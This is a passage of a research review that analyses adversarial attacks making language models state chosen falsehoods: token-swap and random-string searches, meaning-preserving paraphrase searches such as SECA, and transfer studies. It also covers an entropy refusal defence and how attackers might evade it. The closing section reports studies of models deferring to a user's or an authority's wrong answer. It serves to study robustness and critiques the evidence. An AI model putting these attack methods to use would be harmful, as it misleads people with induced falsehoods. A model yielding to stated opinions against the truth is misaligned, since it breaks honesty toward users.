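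The experiment is hard to apply to factual questions. It works for images because thousands of photographs share the label "frog", so noise that makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "frog" can teach another network something about pictures of frogs. A string of tokens that makes a model name the wrong winner of an election may carry no information about the answer to another question. A fair version for language models would need answers that recur across many questions, such as "true" and "false". It would train a new model on altered statements, each labeled with the wrong verdict it induced, and then test whether the new model judges unaltered statements better than chance.

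## Falsehoods induced by altered tokens and random strings

Yao and colleagues, who applied the slogan "not bugs, but features" to language models, measured how often an automatic search could find a prompt that made a model give a particular false answer. They did not run a relabelling experiment. They tested Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat, open chat models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. Both are far weaker than current models, so the exact success rates matter less today than the argument the researchers based on them.

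Yao and colleagues call hallucination a "fundamental feature" of language models, but here "feature" means a basic characteristic, not a pattern in the data. A model could have this characteristic whether or not its true answers depend on brittle patterns.

### How the search works

The researchers collected common-sense questions on subjects such as history, geography and science, and recorded the models' correct answers. They made each answer false by replacing its subject, predicate or object, so that "Joe Biden" became "Donald Trump" in the sentence about the 2020 election. The search then looked for a prompt x that maximises

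log p(ỹ | x),

where ỹ is the false answer and p is the probability that the model gives to it after reading x. The search swaps tokens in the prompt, keeps the swaps that raise this number, and repeats. It uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which swaps will help.

The formula has no term for truth, so the search would run the same way if ỹ were a correct answer or an unrelated sentence.

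Yao and colleagues ran two versions of the search. The token-swap version starts from the original question and can replace only a limited number of tokens. The random-string version starts from random tokens, usually 20, and can replace all of them. People then judged whether the model's reply meant the same as the chosen false answer.

| Attack | Model | Success rate | Successes out of 26 | 95% interval |
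|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps | Vicuna-7B | 92.31% | 24 | 76–98% |
| Token swaps | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 53.85% | 14 | 35–71% |
| Random string, 20 tokens | Vicuna-7B | 80.77% | 21 | 62–91% |
| Random string, 10 tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 23.08% | 6 | 11–42% |
| Random string, 20 tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 30.77% | 8 | 17–50% |
| Random string, 30 tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 65.38% | 17 | 46–81% |

Yao and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but all these rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26. They also print 26 altered questions for Vicuna-7B. For LLaMA2 they print 14 token-swap prompts and 8 random strings, which match the numbers of successes if there were 26 questions. One question, about the author of the Narnia books, appears twice, so only 25 are different.

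The Wilson intervals are wide because there were so few questions. Vicuna-7B was clearly easier to attack than LLaMA2. The two-question difference between strings of 10 and 20 tokens could easily be chance, but the rise from 8 successes to 17 at 30 tokens probably isn't.

Some of the printed replies also raise doubts about the scoring. LLaMA2 had already answered the unaltered question about the equator incorrectly, naming the South Pole, so the attack didn't cause that error. In two other cases, LLaMA2 gave the false answer and immediately corrected it, for example by saying that Charles Dickens wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and then that Shakespeare did. In a fourth case, the "false" answer was that the new millennium began in 2001, which is correct by a strict count of years. Without these four, LLaMA2's success rate under token swaps would be 10 out of 26, or 38%.

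The random-string result for Vicuna-7B has a bigger problem, because about nine of the 21 replies that Yao and colleagues print are true statements, such as a remark that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or refusals. Even if all five unprinted attacks succeeded, the success rate would be about 17 out of 26, or 65%, instead of the reported 81%. These problems make the rates unreliable, but enough cases are clear to show that the search can often make both models state a chosen falsehood.

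### Hints in the altered prompts

Many of the altered prompts contain a piece of the false answer.

| Subject of the question | Text that the search inserted | Vicuna-7B's false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of Apple | "Barry" | Barry Diller |
| Capital of France | "UK" | London |
| Gas that plants absorb in photosynthesis | "Ox" | Oxygen |
| 16th president of the United States | "Napole" | Napoleon Bonaparte |
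| Capital of the United States | "NY" | New York |
| Main language of Brazil | "tiempo", "mejor" | Spanish |

By a fairly generous count, 9 of the 26 token-swap prompts for Vicuna-7B contain a hint of this kind. Prompts for LLaMA2 also contain such hints. The one that led it to call London the capital of France includes "Londres" and "britannique", and the one that led it to say a pipe organ has 88 keys includes "Kirche", the German word for church.

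Hints appear because the objective favors words that make the target answer more likely, and language models often reuse words from their prompts. Putting "Barry" in the prompt is one way to make "Barry Diller" more likely. In one search that Yao and colleagues tracked, the swap that introduced "Barry" was among those that helped most. Models can also copy prompt words into the rest of the reply. After naming the white shark as the largest mammal, Vicuna-7B mentioned "The Lion Cub in the Oslob pack", a string of stray words from its altered prompt.

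People can easily read "Barry" or "UK", so these cases can't support a claim about cues that people cannot read. They look more like suggestion, as when an interviewer puts a wrong name in a question.

Other alterations changed the meaning of the question, which a permitted change must not do. The photosynthesis question lost the word "photosynthesis" and became "Ox specific gift they absorbed by plants from the surrounding air?" The raisin question lost the detail that the fruit is dried. In the Narnia question, the search damaged the word "Narnia", and Vicuna-7B replied that J.K. Rowling wrote a fantasy series about Harry Potter. That reply is wrong about Narnia but close to the truth about Harry Potter. Liang and colleagues similarly criticize earlier attacks for inserting nonsense or altering the intent of the question, which they say gave little insight into how falsehoods arise in real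 use.

The search starts from random strings, but by the end many of them read like lists of keywords. One that made LLaMA2 credit Johannes Kepler with the law of gravitation includes "forces", "law" and "German mathemat astronomers", and the reply describes Kepler as a German mathematician and astronomer. Another contains "Romeo", "Plot" and "Scult", and Vicuna-7B replied that a French writer named Scult wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

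Hints don't explain every success. In the altered election question, neither "meagn" nor "IF" suggests Donald Trump, and nothing obvious in the altered question about the king of the jungle suggests a tiger. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied a larger set of nonsense prompts found by a similar search. On average, about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the text it was meant to produce, and prompts with more shared tokens weren't significantly more successful. But their count would miss a hint such as "Londres", because it isn't the same token as "London". They also found that prompts aimed at sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences. Hints like these are recognizable to someone who knows what to look for, but they leave some of the prompts' influence unexplained.

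### What the theorem proves

Yao and colleagues support their experiments with the theorem that suitable changes to the input of an attention block can force it to produce any target output. Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. Inside the model, each token is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers. In simplified form, attention outputs a weighted average,

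o = Σ a_i W x_i,

where x_i is the embedding of token i, W is a matrix of learned weights, and the a_i are positive numbers that add up to 1.

The proof replaces every embedding with the target's embedding, e. Every term in the average then contains the same vector, We, so the output is We regardless of the attention weights. The proof is valid, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. This is like replacing every pixel in a photograph of a dog with the corresponding pixel from a photograph of a plane. Even a perfect classifier would then answer "plane", so that answer wouldn't show a weakness.

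The proof works for any W, even the random weights of an untrained model, so it is not evidence of brittle cues. The accompanying experiment has the same limitation. The researchers adjusted the embeddings until the attention patterns in Vicuna-7B closely matched those that went with a false reply, which shows only that such a change can be found when nothing restricts it.

An unrestricted change to even one embedding can encode a long passage of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one freely adjustable vector in front of a language model's input without changing the model. With a suitable vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a book passage of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For randomly chosen words, which the model can't predict from context, the maximum was 792 tokens.

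These lengths are plausible given how much information a vector can hold. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits to specify, so the vector has room for roughly 1,931 tokens. A false answer of a dozen tokens would use about 200 bits, so an attacker who can change embeddings freely can in effect write the answer into the input.

A theorem about brittleness would need to restrict the attacker. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this kind for a single attention step. They derive a limit on the outputs someone can reach by controlling only some of the input tokens. The limit depends on how much the model's weight matrices can stretch a vector, so it can differ between trained models. The result concerns control over outputs and doesn't identify which features of a question predict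 the true answer.

### Refusing when the first token is uncertain

Yao and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its reply,

H = −Σ p_j log p_j,

where p_j is the probability of token j. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token a probability of 1, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, five equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 1.6. Vicuna-7B usually had low entropy on the original questions and higher entropy on the altered prompts, so the defence refuses to answer when entropy is above a threshold.

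At a threshold of 1.6, the model still answered every original question. It refused 12 of the 26 random strings (46.1%) and 16 of the 26 token-swap prompts (61.5%). With a lower threshold, the model would refuse more of them but would also refuse ordinary questions.

The defence could refuse ordinary requests more often than the test suggests. The researchers seem to have picked the threshold after seeing the results. Even if they had fixed it in advance, no refusals in 26 questions would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 11%. Answers to short factual questions also tend to have predictable openings, such as "The capital city of France is". A story can begin in many good ways, so its first token may have high entropy without any attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could also search for prompts that keep entropy low.

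### Steerability is not reliance

The main gap in the argument is that it infers how a model answers ordinary questions from what a prompt can make it say. Most language models are steerable by design, since people want them to write whatever the prompt calls for. If someone asks a model to repeat the sentence "The capital of France is London" and it does so, we learn nothing about how it knows that the capital is Paris.

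Cherepanova and Zou used a search much like Yao and colleagues', but many of their targets were ordinary sentences. They took 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles and looked for 20-token nonsense prompts that would make a model reproduce each one exactly. The search succeeded for 66% of the sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B. With 30-token prompts, LLaMA2's rate rose to 67%. Yao and colleagues' success rate rose similarly, from 31% to 65%, when they lengthened their random strings from 20 to 30 tokens. The two teams scored success differently, but a search seems able to steer these models towards ordinary encyclopedia sentences about as readily as towards falsehoods.

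Cherepanova and Zou also compared nonsense prompts with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. On the Wikipedia sentences, successful nonsense prompts gave each token of the target an average probability of about 77% in Vicuna-7B, compared with 91% for the plain request. In LLaMA2-7B, the average was 55% for the nonsense prompts and 15% for the plain request. (These averages are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses.) For Vicuna-7B at least, the nonsense was a less effective way of giving an instruction the model would follow anyway.

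Some texts are much harder to elicit than others. Fewer than 3% of searches succeeded when the targets were random strings of tokens. Shorter targets were easier, and for Vicuna-7B the success rate was 91% for targets of up to 10 tokens but under 20% for those of more than 22. Success also depended on what the model had learned. When the targets were 60 short texts about the Harry Potter books, the search succeeded for 66% of them on the original LLaMA2-7B but only 36% on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books.

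Yao and colleagues' experiment would have been more informative if they had also searched for prompts that produce the true answers, starting from the same random strings. Their false answers were mostly short, fluent sentences with one name or word changed, which is the easiest kind of target. If "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs" were much easier to produce than the same sentence with Barry Diller's name, the difference would indicate how much the model's knowledge hinders the search for false answers. The success rate for false answers alone doesn't separate this effect from the general ease of making the model produce a short sentence.

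A few chosen tokens can steer a model towards either the right continuation or a very improbable one. Bhargava and colleagues placed up to 10 chosen tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and tested whether they could make a particular next token the model's top choice. They succeeded in at least 97% of cases for the token that actually came next, and in at least 85% for the model's 75 most likely tokens. With four tokens or fewer, they could also make some of the least likely tokens the top choice.

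Irrelevant instructions can also raise or lower the accuracy of newer models. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, left the test questions intact and searched for general instructions unrelated to them. Another language model wrote the instructions, and a filter rejected any containing words related to the task. When the search rewarded correct answers, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven tests, compared with 59.8% when told to think step by step and 68.0% with prompts that an automatic method had tuned to each test. When the search rewarded wrong answers, it found instructions that usually lowered accuracy more than telling the model to "Pick the most incorrect answer". Other instructions made models favour the first option on a list, or give even or prime numbers as answers to maths problems.

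Some of these instructions may also contain hints. The researchers told the writing model to use themes of misdirection to lower accuracy, and themes of coming first to favour the first option. But the experiment avoids a major weakness of the token-swap attack, because the question doesn't change. It also makes the gap in the argument easier to see, since the added instruction isn't part of an ordinary question and so can't be a cue the model was already using.

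A small calculation shows why a successful attack leaves the matter open. Suppose a model's log-odds for Biden over Trump are 5, which is a probability of 99.3%, and an altered prompt lowers them to −2, or 12%. There are at least two ways this could happen:

| | Readable words | Brittle pattern, original prompt | Brittle pattern, altered prompt | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
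| Model A | 5 | 0 | −7 | 5 | −2 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5 | −2 |

The two models give the same answers with the same confidence before and after the attack, but only Model B relied on the brittle pattern. If we deleted the pattern from the original question, Model A's log-odds would stay at 5, while Model B's would fall to 1, a probability of 73%.

In the election example, the search damaged the word "who" and removed the question mark. Neither predicts "Biden" on ordinary questions, since both occur in questions with all kinds of answers. The words that identify the answer, such as "presidential election" and "2020", were still there. The stray tokens may have interfered with how Vicuna-7B processed those words, which would make it more like Model A. Or the model may have relied on some larger pattern in the phrasing that the new tokens broke up. The experiment can't rule this out, but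 gives no evidence for it.

The fragility of nonsense prompts is a further reason for doubt. Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting or replacing a single token made over 70% of successful prompts fail. Crawford and colleagues found that small crops and similar edits also made the image attacks that exploited quirks of one classifier fail. By analogy, many nonsense prompts may exploit quirks of a particular model, but the analogy is loose because one token in 20 is a larger share of the input than a small crop removes from a photograph.

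### A relabelling experiment on facts

A relabelling experiment with "true" and "false" as the labels could work as follows:

1. Collect many short statements, half of them true, and use a source model that judges most of them correctly.
2. Search for an alteration to each statement that reverses the model's verdict. Keep only the alterations that independent readers say preserve the meaning.
3. Label every altered statement with the wrong verdict, so that true statements have the label "false" and false ones the label "true".
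4. Train a new model on the altered statements, then test it on unaltered statements about other people, places and events.

Because there are only two possible verdicts, this is like the image experiment in which every dog was labeled "frog". A new model that relied on the statements' meaning would learn to give the wrong verdict and score close to 0%. One that learned only patterns specific to the alterations would score about 50%. A score well above 50% would suggest that the alterations contained patterns that also distinguish true statements from false ones in ordinary text.

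Ilyas and colleagues trained their new image classifiers from random weights, but the new language model has to be pretrained because one with random weights can't interpret text. A pretrained model has already learned many of the facts. If the training on wrong labels were too weak to change its classifications, it would score well above 50% from pretraining alone, and the experiment would appear to have succeeded.

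The experiment would therefore need one control group of models trained on the same statements and wrong labels without alterations, and another trained on statements with harmless rewordings not chosen to fool a model. If the models trained on adversarial alterations scored much higher than both groups, prior knowledge couldn't explain the difference. A third control could use alterations that fool only the source model. These should teach the new model nothing useful, as happened with the non-transferring noise in images.

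The researchers would also need to check the alterations for readable hints, since an added word such as "supposedly" might signal a false claim to both people and models. They could show people only the changed words and ask them to guess the label. If people guessed well, the new model might be learning from those visible cues. Even a clear positive result would show only that the hidden patterns are useful, not that the original model relies on them.

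Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on facts. The closest work is on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard method. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train another model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A relabelling experiment on facts should therefore try more than one way of training the new model.

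Subliminal learning makes it more plausible that a language model could learn from patterns that people can't read. But a liking for cats is a general tendency, whereas judging facts requires different answers to different statements. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on number sequences. The trait these student models picked up also affected how they represented images, and much of that effect came from a constant component of the change in the student. In a test of facts, a constant shift might make a model answer "true" more often, but this alone wouldn't raise its score above 50% if half the statements were false.

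The altered statements may be the hardest part of the experiment to supply. It requires thousands of changes that reverse a model's verdict but keep the statement's meaning, and many of the prompts that Yao and colleagues found would not preserve the meaning.

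## Falsehoods induced by faithful paraphrases

Many prompts from the 2023 token attack contained part of the false answer or no longer asked the original question. Liang and colleagues designed SECA (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks) to avoid both problems. It rewords a question in fluent English without changing the meaning, and searches for the wording that makes a chosen wrong answer most likely. This is the closest counterpart in text to faint pixel noise, because a person should give the same answer to both versions. For example, a model correctly answered 12 when asked for the value of p in 24 = 2p, but answered 8 when the question was reworded in terms of doubling p.

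### How the search works

SECA uses multiple-choice questions. The model first names a letter and then explains its choice. The objective is the same as Yao and colleagues', with two limits: the prompt must be fluent, and it must mean the same as the original question. The target is the wrong letter to which the model gives the highest probability. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with three copies of the original question.
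2. Have a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, write three rewordings of each.
3. Keep the rewordings that make the wrong letter more likely than the best one so far.
4. Have a stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, reject any that fail the five tests of equivalence.
5. Carry the three most damaging survivors into the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

The search therefore tries at most 270 rewordings of a question, a tiny share of those possible. It doesn't test them for fluency, because Liang and colleagues assume that a language model asked for a rewording will write normal English. They checked this afterwards using perplexity, which measures how badly another language model (here GPT-2, an old one) predicts a text. The rewordings scored about as well as the original questions.

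One printed search starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and after nine steps reaches "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" Each step looks harmless, but the final question omits the word "wild".

### How often the search succeeds

The test set had 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Liang and colleagues kept only questions for which every target model gave the correct letter the highest probability. They counted a success when the target model chose a wrong letter and another model, GPT-4.1, judged the explanation to be false or unfaithful to the question.

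They sampled replies with some randomness and mainly report whether at least one of 30 attempts succeeded. This inflates the rates, so the rate for a single attempt is more informative. Even without any rewording, Llama-3-8B failed at least once in 30 attempts on 56% of the original questions, averaged over subjects.

| Model | Original question, one attempt | Reworded question, one attempt | Reworded question, any of 30 attempts |
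|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 29% | 83% |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1% | 6% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | under 1% | 13% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1% | 25% | 35% |

*Unweighted averages over the 16 subjects, calculated from the rates that Liang and colleagues report for each subject.*

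The researchers also attacked the larger GPT-4 on about a third of the questions, and it failed 29% of the time in a single attempt. They searched for rewordings separately for each model, so these results don't show whether a rewording that makes one model fail also makes another fail.

The change in probability can be large even when the attack fails. For GPT-4o-Mini, the search raised the log-probability of the wrong letter by an average of 8.2, which multiplies the probability by about 3,700. But a wrong letter with an initial probability of one in a million would then reach only 0.4%.

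### Whether the rewordings keep the meaning

Liang and colleagues report no errors of meaning in SECA's rewordings, but they used the same model as a checker both to filter the rewordings and to score them. Their comparison of the checker with two human annotators is a better guide. Neither annotator accepted a pair of questions that the checker had rejected, but one rejected 23% of the pairs it had accepted and the other rejected 32%. The reported figures fit a sample of 52 pairs, in which the checker accepted 31 and the annotators rejected 7 and 10 of those 31, respectively.

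If unfaithful rewordings were spread evenly, removing a third of the successes would lower GPT-4o-Mini's single-attempt rate from 18% to 12%, still far above the rate for the original questions. But they may be concentrated among the successes, because the search selects any rewording that changes the answer, and slightly changing the question is an easy way to do that. Morris and colleagues found this problem in attacks on text classifiers. The true rate for SECA is probably well above zero, but the human check is too small to show how far above.

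### Errors of knowledge and errors of reasoning

A wrong answer can mean that the new wording kept the model from recalling a fact, or that the model had what it needed and reasoned badly. The p = 8 reply was a reasoning error. The model correctly wrote that 2p must equal 24, so it had interpreted the new wording correctly, but it then wrote "24/2=12/2=6/1=8". Because the prompt ended with "The correct answer is option:", the model had to give a letter before any working, and the working then arrived at that letter. This falsehood gives little reason to think that the model's interpretation of the question depended on the original phrasing.

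Liang and colleagues find fewer successes in machine learning, law, philosophy and chemistry, which they describe as based on recall. For GPT-4o-Mini, the single-attempt success rate was 3% in law and 5% in philosophy, compared with 27% in mathematics and 34% in conceptual physics. But the rate was 32% in clinical knowledge, which seems to need at least as much recall as law. With an average of about 22 questions per subject, the pattern is only suggestive.

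In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave the model a text containing the answer, which reduced the need for recall. They changed only the question, and counted an attack as successful when a previously faithful answer no longer matched the text. Their version of SECA needs only the model's replies, which a second model scores for signs of hallucination.

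On ANAH-v2, a set of fairly easy questions about people, places and events, this attack succeeded against 10% of GPT-5-chat's faithful answers, 24% of GPT-5-mini's and 40% of MiniMax-M2.1's. The highest rate for any of the commercial models, 70% for GPT-5-mini, came from FaithEval, whose texts are deliberately false. A model that ignores these texts and relies on its training may give the true answer, so these successes can't count as induced falsehoods. Some successes on the other datasets are refusals. When Sharma and colleagues had a model classify the failures from this attack, it found faulty inference in 29%, refusing or hedging in 23% and misreading of the text in 11%. Rewording can therefore disrupt how a model reasons or responds after reading a text, even when the text contains the facts.

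### Transfer and models that reason before answering

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested whether rewordings that cause errors in factual recall in one model also do so in others. They trained a small language model to write such rewordings instead of searching anew for each question. It received no reward for a rewording that the judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated as different in meaning. It received more reward when its rewordings varied and when they made Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answer wrongly. They then tested its rewordings on other models, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording.

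The table gives the results for SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The last column shows how often at least one of five rewordings would fail if each failed independently at the rate for a single rewording.

| Model | One rewording fails | At least one of five fails | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88.2% |
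| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 40.7% |

The rewordings caused errors in models that were not used in the training, though GPT-5 was much more robust than the rest. On the other two datasets, a single rewording made GPT-5 fail on only 8.3% and 6.2% of the questions it had answered correctly.

The larger models' failures were concentrated in certain questions. When DeepSeek-V3 failed a question under at least one of the five rewordings, it failed under about four of them on average. A model that answers the original wording correctly but nearly all the rewordings incorrectly may have been lucky the first time or may have memorised the original. A difference in how the judge treated the replies could also produce this pattern. Qwen2.5-3B's failures were spread across most of the questions, as one would expect if its answers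 depended on small details of wording.

It is less clear whether the models share particular weaknesses. Yu and colleagues trained two reworders, one about twice the size of the other. Across the three datasets, the larger one raised Qwen2.5-3B's single-rewording failure rate by 7 to 16 percentage points, but GPT-5's by less than 2. Much of the transfer to GPT-5 may therefore reflect the general difficulty of reworded questions, which any sufficiently varied paraphrase might cause.

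DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3 but reasons at length before it answers. Its failure rate was about 2 points lower than V3's on SimpleQuestions, 3 points higher on PopQA and almost the same on TruthfulQA. Reasoning first did not make factual answers noticeably less sensitive to wording in these two models, perhaps because extra steps don't help much when the model needs to recall a single fact.

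Liang and colleagues had excluded reasoning models because SECA requires the position of the answer letter to be known in advance, and chains of reasoning vary in length. In 2026, *REALISTA* reported successful attacks on large reasoning models that answer in their own words, a setting where earlier realistic attacks had failed. The method first collects valid rewordings of a question and represents each one as a direction, the change it makes in a model's internal representation of the question. It then searches over mixtures of these directions. For example, it can combine a large part of the change from making the question passive with a small part of the change from replacing its main verb.

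On open models, *REALISTA* matched or outperformed existing realistic attacks. Mixing directions lets the search reach wordings that step-by-step paraphrasing would miss, so SECA's success rates probably understate the worst case. But a mixture of two faithful rewordings may not be faithful, so the meaning of the resulting wording still needs to be checked. The finding about reasoning models also doesn't distinguish failures of recall from faulty reasoning.

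### How often ordinary rewordings change an answer

All of these attacks look for harmful wordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used paraphrases that were not selected to cause errors. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, discarded near-copies, and kept only those that passed two automatic checks of meaning. They gave the questions to 13 models with no randomness in the replies. People who examined about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

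Rewording factual questions barely changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its score fell from 76.3% to 73.7%, though some other models improved slightly.

Individual answers changed much more. A model's most common result across the different wordings differed from its result on the original for up to 23% of questions. Faghih and colleagues classify results as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so not all of these changes are induced falsehoods. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, 21.8% of the results changed. But it answered only 9.1% of the questions correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across wordings, so at least 5.9 of the 21.8 points were changes between wrong answers and non-answers.

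The same arithmetic bounds how many correct answers were lost. On TruthfulQA, 16.5% of GPT-3.5's results changed while its accuracy rose by half a point. Gains must have slightly outnumbered losses, so it lost at most 15% of its correct answers. On SimpleQA it lost at least a quarter of them, though it had few correct answers to begin with. These results are by majority vote, and a single rewording could cause larger losses.

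The best available evidence on newer models is GPT-5's failure rate of 6% to 10% under one of Yu and colleagues' rewordings. Since they trained their reworder to cause errors, an ordinary rewording probably flips fewer than one in ten of GPT-5's correct answers to similar questions. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

Rewording lowered average scores more consistently in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, every model lost between 3 and 6.5 points. The loss was similar for weak and strong models, which suggests that a few faulty paraphrases may be responsible, perhaps ones that dropped a condition from the problem. There was disagreement in the human check on 2% to 8% of pairs, which would be enough to explain much of the loss. However, Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions.

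Memorisation is another possible cause. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models were less accurate on paraphrased science questions, and noted that models may have seen benchmark questions during training. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that more models tended to do better on the original wording when the benchmark was older, as we would expect if they had memorised the questions, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The exact wording of a memorised question would be a brittle cue to its answer, but it would help only with questions the model had already seen, so it couldn't support truthfulness in general.

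The stable averages don't rule out reliance on brittle patterns, as the toy problem with one strong cue and a hundred weak ones shows. If we redraw all hundred weak cues at random while keeping the label and the strong cue, the classifier's accuracy stays at 98.8%, and only 1.2% of its correct answers become wrong. The adversary's shift lowers accuracy to 4.3%. An ordinary paraphrase may work like a redraw, replacing one set of helpful brittle patterns with another. If a model relies on such patterns, we should therefore expect a large gap between the effects of random rewording and worst-case search. But we should also expect that gap if the search finds a rare wording that disrupts an otherwise sound process.

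### What the damaging paraphrases have in common

Liang and colleagues found that in nearly all subjects, SECA's final rewordings were longer than the original questions and used a more varied vocabulary. The exceptions were philosophy, where the original questions already had a varied vocabulary, and US history, where they were already long. The researchers suggest that the extra variation hides the point of the question.

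The way they generated the rewordings provides a simpler explanation. They asked for styles such as "linguistically rich", "sophisticated" and "expressive", so even the harmless rewordings were probably longer and more varied than the originals. Comparing the rewordings with the originals therefore can't separate the features that fooled the models from the features they asked for, or show whether particular sentence structures or rare words are responsible. To find out whether length or vocabulary matters, one would have to compare successful and unsuccessful rewordings of the same question.

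*The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately builds linguistic nuances into questions while trying to preserve what the user wants to know. The paper reports that the resulting prompts transfer well between models and cause factual errors in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, even when the models use methods meant to improve factual accuracy. If a style chosen in advance reliably causes errors, then people can recognize the relevant property of the wording and partly predict which questions will fail.

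A direct test would be to show people several faithful rewordings of a question, only one of which made the model answer falsely, and ask them to pick it out. If they did no better than chance, even after studying many solved examples, this would be evidence that the difference is hard for people to see. In the studies described here, people judged whether two questions meant the same thing, but were not asked which one would cause an error.

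### Comparison with the four requirements

These experiments come closest to meeting the second requirement, that a change which preserves meaning can remove or reverse a cue. Even allowing for doubtful paraphrases, faithful rewordings sometimes turn correct answers into false ones. But the experiments show only that the model's answer changes. They don't identify a pattern in the prompt that the rewording removed or reversed, so Nakkiran's objection applies.

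They don't establish the first or third requirement. Nobody has extracted from the successful paraphrases a pattern that predicts true answers on ordinary questions, so we can't test whether people can read it. The known differences in length and vocabulary are easy to read, but there is no evidence that they predict which answers are true.

The evidence on reliance is also ambiguous. One of Sharma and colleagues' attacks leaves the original question intact and adds at most three tokens at the end. On ANAH-v2, it succeeded against 53% of Llama-3.1-8B's faithful answers, compared with 20% for a version of SECA that rewords the question. The three-token attack can't have worked by removing a helpful pattern from the question, because every original word is still there. A paraphrase could also cause errors through the words it adds, so its success doesn't show that the model relied on the original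 wording.

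## Falsehoods induced by cues that people can read

The paraphrase attacks turn true answers into false ones without showing which pattern in the wording was responsible. For many other falsehoods, researchers have found a pattern that anyone can see in the prompt. A model may repeat a popular myth, agree with a user's mistaken opinion, accept a false assumption in the question, or answer because it recognizes a name. The more falsehoods such cues explain, the less reason there is to attribute falsehoods to patterns that people can't read.

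### Popular misconceptions

Models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misunderstanding. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, perhaps because they had learned the myths better. Kalai and colleagues call this cause of error "garbage in, garbage out" and note that training after pretraining reduces such errors.

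The cue here is the subject of the question, such as a smashed mirror. People often write about smashed mirrors and seven years of bad luck together, so mentioning a smashed mirror makes the bad luck a likely continuation, even though it is a superstition. These are ordinary errors with a readable cause rather than induced falsehoods, because nobody altered the question and the model may answer falsely however it is worded.

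### A user's stated opinion

Adding an opinion to a question can make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise answer correctly. Researchers call this factual sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence favouring a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is C". To make the wrong option tempting, they used the one that another model rated most plausible.

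The researchers then varied who endorsed the wrong option. The user's opinion had more effect than an unnamed acquaintance's, but a professor's or a textbook's had far more effect than the user's. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

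In some trials, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in these trials, and a separate task confirmed that the models had understood who would see the answer. Models that were only trying to please the user should have deferred less when the user couldn't see the answer, so these models seem to treat the user's opinion largely as evidence.

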